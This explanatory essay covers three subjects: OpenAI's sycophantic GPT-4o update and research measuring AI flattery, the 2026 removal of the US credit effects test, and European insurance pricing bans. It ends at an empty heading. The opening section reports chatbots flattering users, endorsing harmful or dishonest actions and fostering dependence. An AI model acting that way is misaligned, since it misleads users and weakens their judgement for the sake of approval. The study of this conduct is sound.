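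The last row of the table affects neither the training nor the test. A user who spends her savings on the plan may regret the flattering answer, but only after she has clicked the button. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that people rate flattery highly even when it affects them badly. In the experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Those who got the endorsing chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted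 it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Participants gave these ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiment does not show whether they later regretted the advice. It also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Still, it shows that a company's ratings could rise while its users became less willing to apologise.

However, user approval is probably not the main origin of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. In the dataset with the largest gap, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the dataset with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

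Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the flattery seems to come from earlier training, including the example answers that developers choose.

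These results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation. They concern where sycophancy comes from in general, while OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before. A new reward signal could have strengthened an existing tendency.

### A missing test, or a fault that appears only in use

The simplest reading is that OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test and has since added one. Researchers had published such tests by 2023, so the company could have used one. After the rollback, it began adding them to its launch process. Its system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation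 on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists an early measurement with real users, in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

Another interpretation is that some faults appear only in real use. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, after its launch tests had missed it. Sycophancy also depends on what the model knows about the user, so a test without a user profile would miss some of it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

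Test results can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from companies' chat websites with those from their *APIs*, the connections programmers use. A tester who uses only the API may therefore misjudge what ordinary users get.

Tests can also become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran older kinds of sycophancy test on four recent models and measured a rate of zero in 22 of 24 results. It attributes the zeros to the tests no longer being hard enough, because newer tests still find plenty of sycophancy.

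A missing test explains the April failure well, since the fault was known and measurable. The other explanation matters more for faults that nobody has identified yet, because nobody can write a specific test for them. But neither explanation accounts for the expert testers, who had vague but informed doubts before the launch. OpenAI had no rule that let such doubts outweigh good test results.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to block launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and publish each update's known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes sycophancy scores, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a tester's doubts have stopped a launch.

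### How much current models flatter

In the best-known comparison of models with human judgement, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Reddit users are an imperfect standard, but the finding held up against other human judges. The models included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced.

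*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested newer systems, asking 102 models from 17 companies for advice and counting the considerations for and against the user's position. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, which is not always a fault, since some users have good ideas. There was no trend towards more sycophancy over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) followed three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48, leaving the newest generation no better than the oldest.

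*FIGS* (2026) is more informative because it also tests for the opposite fault. It put eight current models through 390 conversations that tempted them to flatter and 110 in which the user deserved support. Five of the eight flattered in roughly half or more of the first group. The models then repeated the test with an instruction to prioritise accuracy. The results for two of them were:

| | Flattered the user | Flattered, with accuracy instruction | Failed to give deserved support | Failed to support, with accuracy instruction |
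|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra (OpenAI) | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

The instruction greatly reduced flattery, but all eight models became worse at giving deserved support. A company that tested only for flattery would miss this decline.

The trade-off also appears when developers aim for warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. The researchers asked each question with and without a wrong belief stated by the user, such as "I think the answer is X". This let them separate errors caused by agreeing with the user from errors the model would have made anyway.

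### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint after it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users who found the new model cold protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure probably understates how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, because it is a share of all users and only paying users could choose the model.

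OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update before the protests, so the protesters were asking for a different version of GPT-4o. That version still scored much worse for sycophancy than its replacement.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Other users objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-5.

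Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o (a post could give two), 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights or fair treatment. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, while ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so they show what committed protesters thought but are weak evidence about users in general.

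Many protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o scored 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini scored 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41, but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice. These results are only moderate evidence against the protesters' claim, because an AI model did the scoring and GPT-5-mini is one of the smaller models of its generation. Many protesters had probably been comparing GPT-4o with a different model.

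The complaint about notice seems sound, because people had built work around GPT-4o and OpenAI accepted that some of them needed more time to switch. The emotional complaint is harder to judge. The loss of a source of comfort can be real, but some of that comfort may have come from the excessive agreement that OpenAI was right to reduce. According to Wu, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements.

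In response to both groups, OpenAI now lets users select a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth. The company had argued in its first account that no single default could suit 500 million people. That does not settle who should set the values that every version shares.

A friendly tone doesn't require flattery. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies distorted people's judgement about equally whether they sounded warm or machine-like. A model could in principle be kind about a user's feelings and candid about what she did, although the research on warmth training suggests that developers find it hard to get one without losing some of the other.

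### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection laws by harming children and misleading adults about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt others or kill themselves. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

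According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to impose civil penalties and damages.

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. The company also called for policies that apply to the whole AI industry. Levy reports that, according to OpenAI, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

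The states' claims are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI has admitted that the April 2025 update was sycophantic and that it launched the update despite some testers' doubts. But it describes the flattery as an unintended result of training, while the states allege that the company deliberately designed it to win trust and keep people talking. The company's two accounts of the update do not establish that intention or show that the update caused any of the injuries in the complaints.

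## How American lending law changed what counts as a compliant credit model

OpenAI withdrew its update because the chatbot fell short of a standard the company had already published, whereas in American lending the standard itself changed. On 21 July 2026, the effects test, which covered unintended discrimination, was removed from Regulation B. Anyone who brings a challenge under the regulation now has to show that the discrimination was intentional.

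### The effects test in three steps

The effects test came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a job requirement could be unlawful if it disproportionately shut out Black workers and had no proper connection to the job, whatever the employer's motive. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act three years later. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which was responsible for writing Regulation B at the time, said that Congress had meant the *Griggs* approach to apply to credit.

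A dispute under the test has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a practice falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The challenger shows that a less discriminatory alternative would reasonably serve the need as well.

With credit models, much depends on the third step, because the first two often do little to settle the outcome. Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm that tests such models, says in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) that it is not unusual to find a significant disparity for at least one protected group. A lender can then often meet the second step by showing that its model predicts defaults.

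In the first step, Relman Colfax compares groups without controlling for credit factors, because even a legitimate factor may have a less discriminatory substitute. The regression in the Apple Card investigation, by contrast, compared men and women with equivalent credit files.

Someone challenging a lender's credit model normally has access to neither the model nor the lender's data, so finding a less discriminatory alternative is hard. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) says such alternatives were a "legal backwater" for decades and argues that lenders should make reasonable efforts to look for them.

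### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

An accuracy score counts a model's mistakes regardless of whom they affect, so two models can score about the same while making mistakes about different people. They will usually agree on applicants who are clearly safe or clearly risky and disagree about those near the cut-off, where a small change in the variables can turn a rejection into an approval. If one group has many members near the cut-off, the choice of model can change that group's approval rate a lot while barely affecting overall accuracy.

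Researchers use the term *model multiplicity* when many models are equally accurate at the same task. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often build a large set of such models and choose the one with the smallest disparate impact. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* goes further, suggesting that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases.

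FinRegLab (2023), a research organisation, found that machine learning could make credit decisions fairer because it gives lenders more tools for reducing disparate impacts. This may be too optimistic, given the FTC's failed search for a less discriminatory insurance score, although a modern lender can try many more combinations of variables.

The simplest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to remove a variable, retrain the model and measure the change in its accuracy and in the gap between groups. Software can repeat this for many combinations of variables and settings. Another technique, *adversarial debiasing*, uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and feeds the results back into the first model's training. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents an audit that outsiders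 can use to prove a less discriminatory model exists by producing one.

Anyone who tries thousands of models on the same records will find some that look fairer by chance. A lender or challenger therefore needs to check a promising alternative on applicants whose records were not used in the search.

### A hypothetical lender with two models

Suppose a lender tests two models on 100,000 applicants, of whom 80,000 are white and 20,000 are Black. Neither model uses race, and each approves 50,000 people. Model A relies heavily on the length of an applicant's credit history. Model B gives that less weight and also considers rent payments. Assume the lender knows how everyone would have repaid. (Real lenders don't, because they never see repayments from people they reject.)

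| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 42,400 (53%) | 40,800 (51%) |
| Black applicants approved | 7,600 (38%) | 9,200 (46%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 2,500 (5.0%) | 2,550 (5.1%) |

The *adverse impact ratio* is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. For Model A, it is 38 / 53, or 0.72. A challenger could use that figure at the first step, and the lender could answer at the second that Model A predicts defaults. At the third, the challenger would point to Model B, and the two sides would argue about whether it serves the lender equally well.

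The answer depends on how they compare the models. One method is to estimate how much Model A's default rate might vary by chance. With 50,000 loans, it could plausibly fall anywhere from about 4.8% to 5.2%. Model B's 5.1% is inside that range, so by this method it performs as well as Model A.

The other method compares the models directly. Suppose both models approve the same 48,000 people, and each also approves 2,000 borderline applicants whom the other rejects. Of those borderline applicants, 200 of Model A's default and 250 of Model B's do. If the two groups were equally risky, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 40 defaults. By this method, Model B is worse and the lender may keep Model A.

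Both calculations are correct. The direct comparison tests whether there is any real difference in accuracy, and the range gives a rough idea of whether the difference is large enough to matter. If each default costs $5,000, the 50 extra defaults cost the lender $250,000, or $5 per loan. Statistics can't determine whether that is too much to pay for a much smaller racial gap.

### The Upstart monitorship

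The lending company Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, disagreed about this choice of method. Upstart's platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, and its model considers where borrowers went to college. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test its model and publish the results.

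Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for colleges of that kind, the model would treat the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

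The monitor found no sign that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race, national origin or sex, but it could not rule out that variables combined inside the model to form one. Gaps in interest rates were too small to trigger further review. But the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both 2021 and 2022, low enough to require a search for alternatives under the monitor's method. The better-known rule of thumb in employment law uses 0.80. The monitor stressed that such a disparity does not by itself show a violation.

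The monitor varied the inputs and settings of Upstart's model and found an alternative that would have reduced the disparity and would probably have been viable. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), describes the alternative as essentially indistinguishable from Upstart's model at predicting defaults alone. But Upstart's model also predicted early repayment, and the alternative's estimated effects on the business were mixed. Upstart had replaced the model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked it to apply the same method to future versions.

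Upstart accepted nearly all of the recommendations, but not the standard for deciding whether an alternative is accurate enough. The monitor wanted to accept any alternative that performed within the likely range of Upstart's existing model. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. It argued that its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions possible, because the lenders and investors who fund it are highly sensitive to errors about risk.

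In reply, the monitor pointed out that some lenders keep using a model until its performance has dropped by a set amount, such as 5%. A lender that tolerates such a drop in ordinary use can't easily claim that the same drop is unacceptable when accepting it would reduce a racial gap. Developers also tune the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score slightly lower. If any real drop rules out an alternative, the lender will rarely adopt one, and the monitor warned that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

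The monitor's standard has a weakness too, because the range widens when there is less data. If the hypothetical lender had only 1,000 loans, Model A's range would run from about 3.6% to 6.4%, and an alternative with a quarter more defaults could pass. A fixed limit on the acceptable loss would avoid this problem, although someone would still have to choose the limit.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor, Relman Colfax, had not verified. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart and called on regulators to explain what they expected. The CFPB had partly done so, informally, in 2023, when an official in charge of fair lending called rigorous searches for alternatives a critical part of compliance.

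### Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest

A state attorney general soon acted against a lender that had allegedly not tested its models at all. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), described two rules at the centre of the case:

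- The *Cohort Default Rate* is the average rate of loan defaults at a college. Earnest used it as a variable in a model, and the state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to be penalised in approvals and loan terms for one product.
- The *Knockout Rule* automatically rejected applicants on the basis of their immigration status.

The Cohort Default Rate, like the school history in England's exam formula, bases part of an applicant's assessment on what earlier students at the same institution did. It may well predict repayment, but under the effects test, Earnest would also have had to consider whether a model without it could predict repayment equally well.

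The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the denial. An applicant who receives the wrong reason may spend months fixing something that had no effect on the decision. According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*, the state relied on its own consumer protection law and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

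Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and the Knockout Rule. It must also set up a detailed governance structure for its use of AI, maintain written policies and report regularly to the attorney general. These duties could catch problems in future models, which removing two inputs would not do.

The case ended in an *assurance of discontinuance*, a settlement that the state filed in court. No court ruled on the allegations, and the announcement included no figures for the racial gaps. The settlement is therefore better evidence of what a state regulator expects of lenders than of how much harm Earnest's models did.

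### The federal rule of April 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November, the CFPB, which took over Regulation B in 2011, proposed removing the regulation's disparate-impact standard, known as the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July.

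The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Lenders still cannot treat applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. They also cannot use a neutral factor as a proxy if they designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on those grounds.

The hypothetical lender can now keep Model A, because its adverse impact ratio of 0.72 is no longer a potential violation of Regulation B and the existence of Model B no longer matters under that regulation. The 1,600 additional Black applicants whom Model B would have approved have no claim under the regulation unless they can show that the lender intended to discriminate.

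The intent requirement is especially important for machine learning. A developer who deliberately adds postcodes to screen out Black applicants still breaks the rule, but a model can learn to use a combination of variables that predicts race without anyone at the company knowing. When Relman Colfax tested Upstart's model, it treated a close proxy as a form of disparate treatment if the variable's predictive value came solely or largely from its link to a protected characteristic. Under the CFPB's new wording, that would not be enough without intent.

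Many opponents of the rule raised this problem. The CFPB answered that neutral policies can still break the law if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability might burden AI developers whose models could expand access to credit. The first point does not help an applicant harmed by an unintentional proxy. The evidence from Upstart on the second point is mixed. Testing did not stop the company from using machine learning or unusual data, but Upstart argued that the monitor's standard would have reduced its models' accuracy unacceptably.

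### The dispute over the statute's wording

The CFPB's main argument is based on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful "to discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other listed characteristics. The CFPB reads this as a ban on decisions made because of those characteristics. It points out that the Act lacks the phrases about results found in laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims.

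| Provision | Key words | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (Civil Rights Act) | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes |
| Housing sales and rentals (Fair Housing Act) | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes |
| Housing-related transactions, including loans (Fair Housing Act) | "discriminate ... because of race" | Yes |
| Hiring and pay (Age Discrimination in Employment Act, one provision) | "discriminate ... because of such individual's age" | No |
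| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | "discriminate ... on the basis of race" | Supreme Court has not decided |

The question is hard because the Supreme Court treated the provisions in the third and fourth rows differently, even though their wording is similar. Civil-rights groups can rely on the third, which is the closest match because it also covers lending. The Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that provision in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), although it contains no phrase about results.

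The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation for that part of its decision, and that other parts of the housing law suggest it also covers unintentional discrimination. For instance, the law protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and they would not need that protection if it covered only intentional discrimination. The CFPB finds no such indication in the credit statute, where the exceptions allow lenders to do things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as considering age in a statistically sound scoring system.

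The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, reads the phrase "on the basis of" the opposite way. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs* itself, and argues that Congress modelled the credit law on that decision. The CFPB responds that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the phrase is little evidence of whether the law covers results. This seems a fair answer to the narrow point about wording.

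The civil-rights groups have a stronger argument from the law's history. When Congress expanded the Act in 1976, a Senate report stated that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. Congress also re-enacted the whole statute that year, as the CFPB acknowledges. This weakens the objection from supporters of the new rule that Congress had written the key wording two years earlier. The CFPB's better argument is that legislators vote on a law's text, not on committee reports.

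The two sides also disagree about the rule for punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was "intentional". Consumer advocates take this to suggest that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the word may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as malice and recklessness.

Lower courts have not settled whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have held that it does, though one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds, and two more have assumed so without deciding. None of the four analysed the text closely. NCLC finds it hard to believe that regulators under presidents of both parties misread the law for 50 years. That long practice is a reason for caution, but courts no longer have to defer to agencies when interpreting statutes, so neither the Federal Reserve's old reading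 nor the CFPB's new one binds them.

### Whether the effects test pushes lenders to consider race

The CFPB also worries that the effects test leads lenders to do what the Act forbids. To avoid liability, a lender has to estimate its applicants' race, compare results and perhaps change its policies in response. The CFPB fears this encourages lenders to balance outcomes by race, which in its view raises constitutional problems. Some lenders add that uncertainty about liability discourages new products. The trade group America's Credit Unions, in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, expects the change to "avoid chilling innovative, inclusive credit programs".

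*Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), a submission from consumer advocates opposing the rule, says the CFPB could not name "a single concrete example" of the harms it wanted to prevent. Some commenters also argued that helping one group of credit applicants need not hurt another, because credit applicants, unlike university applicants, don't compete for a limited number of places.

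Both positions are partly right about the hypothetical lender. Model B treats everyone the same in the sense that it applies one formula to all applicants without using race. But the lender would have chosen it over Model A because of its results by race, and with the total fixed at 50,000 loans, the lender would approve 1,600 fewer white applicants. Whether applicants compete for credit depends on whether the lender can and will make more loans, since it could then approve additional Black applicants without turning away anyone else.

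Upstart's adjustment for colleges with a large racial majority gives the CFPB's worry some support, because it depended directly on the racial make-up of a college's students, although not on the applicant's own race. Upstart introduced it amid criticism from civil-rights groups and senators, before the monitor had tested anything. By contrast, the monitor searched for alternative models by varying the inputs and settings, which did not require treating applicants differently by race. A regulator concerned about racial balancing could have restricted adjustments based on racial make-up and kept the duty to consider better models.

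The 2026 rule also restricts *special purpose credit programs*, the most openly race-conscious option. These programmes offer credit to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it, and lenders could define those groups by race or sex. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. Upstart had proposed a programme aimed at disadvantaged areas when its talks with the monitor stalled.

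### The laws that still apply

The rule changes one regulation, and a lender may still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. One is the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but *Inclusive Communities* still allows such claims under the Act.

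For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, applicants must rely mainly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card, reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful there. Maryland wrote protections against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026. Applicants can also go to federal court, but they would have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

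The hypothetical lender could therefore use Model A for personal loans in a state without an effects test, but might have to defend it in Massachusetts. If it used the model for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act would apply in every state. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls the result a "compliance minefield" for banks. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would probably keep their existing testing programmes for this reason. If so, the rule will matter most for lenders that make no home loans and operate only in states with weaker laws.

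Lenders must also still send applicants a notice with reasons when they refuse credit, because the CFPB did not change the requirements for these notices. A rejected applicant may learn from the notice that her credit history was too short, but she won't learn that another model would have approved her at almost no cost to the lender.

### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to NCLC, the group argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB analysed the costs and benefits inadequately and allowed only 32 days for comments, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The group asked the court to strike down the rule but did not ask for it to be suspended in the meantime.

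On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the groups also challenge the limits on special purpose credit programs and the narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day, and American Banker had predicted in April that litigation could take years.

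Mortgage lenders have gone to court too, suing to overturn a New Jersey rule that, unlike the CFPB's, recognises disparate-impact claims. Even if they win, the Fair Housing Act will still allow such claims over mortgages there.

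## Accurate insurance prices that European authorities banned or allowed

American lenders may not set prices by sex, so the disputes over their models concern neutral variables that produce unequal results. In much of Europe, car insurers openly priced by sex, and had claims data to justify it, until the European Union ended the practice in 2012. Britain later banned another accurate form of pricing, which charged loyal customers more. It still allows insurers to price by postcode, although car insurance costs much more in areas with many ethnic-minority residents.

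### Sex and the Test-Achats ruling

Young men have more car accidents than young women, and their accidents cost more. In Britain, the average claim for an 18-year-old driver was £4,400 for men and £2,700 for women, according to National Law Review. The ABI (2010), the trade association of British insurers, argued that competition kept insurers from overcharging either sex relative to its claims.

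Under the *unisex rule* in a 2004 EU directive, insurers could not use sex to give individuals different premiums or benefits in new contracts after 21 December 2007. But countries could opt out where sex was a determining factor in the risk, if they published accurate data to support the difference. The opt-out worked much like the accuracy test American regulators apply to credit scores. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) lists 16 of the 27 member states as allowing pricing by sex in car insurance.

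Belgium used the opt-out only for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the opt-out was valid. *Igualdad de genero y seguros de coche* (2013) reproduces the judgment of 1 March 2011 in English. The judgment depended on the meaning of equal treatment, which requires the law to treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently. The Council, which represents the member governments, argued that men and women may present different risks, so an insurer that charges them differently is not treating comparable people unequally.

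The Court replied that comparability depends on a law's purpose. The directive's purpose was unisex pricing, and its text described the opt-outs as "exemptions" from that rule, so the EU's legislators had already treated men and women as comparable for insurance. An exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim and breached the equality guarantees in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court declared the opt-out invalid from 21 December 2012.

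The Court held legislators to the political choice they had made in 2004 to disregard sex in insurance pricing. The judges wrote that legislators decide when to act on equality but must then act coherently, and that they may allow transitional periods and limited exemptions. This reasoning does not depend on whether the insurers' data were right, and it does not establish that pricing by sex is always unjust. The Commission accordingly advised that the ruling did not stop insurers from pricing by age or disability.

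### Premiums after the ruling

Suppose equal numbers of young men and women buy car insurance, and the men cost the insurer £1,600 a year on average and the women £1,000. A common price of £1,300 raises the women's premium by 30% and cuts the men's by 19%. Men lose instead with annuities, which pay a regular income for life in return for a lump sum. Women live longer on average, so an insurer that must offer both sexes the same terms pays men less than before. In 2011, before the ban took effect, the economics consultancy Oxera expected men's annuities to fall by 5%, women's life insurance premiums to rise by 30% and young women's car premiums to rise by 11%, according to its *Gender in insurance market*.

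Reports differ widely on how car premiums changed. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported that premiums for women aged 17 to 19 rose by £231 within the first few weeks. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* cites a survey by the AA, a British motoring organisation, in which premiums rose about 12% for women aged 17 to 22 and barely changed for men of that age. The price-comparison website GoCompare studied seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013 and, according to Newcastle University (2016), found that premiums had fallen by £146 overall and had risen only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9.

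In the GoCompare figures, young women's premiums rose by £9 while premiums generally fell, leaving these women about £155 worse off relative to drivers as a whole. None of the three studies could show what prices would have been without the ban. A later UK government review concluded that premiums had stabilised and that businesses faced no significant ongoing costs, but it also noted that the European Commission had difficulty finding reliable data. Young women's premiums probably rose relative to young men's, but nobody has established by how much.

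Newcastle University points out that the Court did not legally require insurers to raise women's prices rather than lower men's. But the ruling did not reduce the number of accidents, so insurers still had to collect roughly the same total and could not have given every man the women's old price.

### Job titles as a possible substitute for sex

Insurers could still use other variables that differ between men and women. European law calls disparate impact *indirect discrimination* and allows it if the insurer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The Commission's guidelines allowed factors correlated with sex as long as they were "true risk factors in their own right". Insurers could therefore set prices by engine size, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, but not by a driver's size or weight.

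Pricing by occupation is harder to classify as banned or allowed. In 2015, Stephen McDonald reported to the Royal Economic Society that men under 50 still appeared to pay more than women because insurers used job titles. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) gives two of his examples: civil engineers, who are mostly men, paid 13% more than average, and dental nurses, who are mostly women, paid 10% less.

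The rating agency Fitch defended occupation as a valid factor that insurers had used long before the ruling. ITIJ mentions a 2011 survey in which pilots of harbour ships, traditionally men, received lower quotes than nurses, the reverse of what a simple proxy for sex would produce. But the survey is weak evidence about later years, because insurers could still use sex directly in 2011 and did not need a proxy.

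*How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2016) provides better evidence. It uses a car insurer's data to compare the industry's usual method, which leaves sex out, with one that also removes proxy effects, much like Lindholm and colleagues' discrimination-free price. Under the usual method, other variables are likely to act as proxies for sex among younger and older drivers. The ban may therefore have had less effect on young drivers, whose premiums had differed most by sex.

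A common kind of audit would miss this. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) requested Italian car-insurance quotes for pairs of profiles that differed in only one attribute, such as sex. If the quotes differ, the insurer is probably using sex, but matching quotes don't rule out the use of job title as a proxy for sex, because both profiles have the same job.

### How insurers charged loyal customers more

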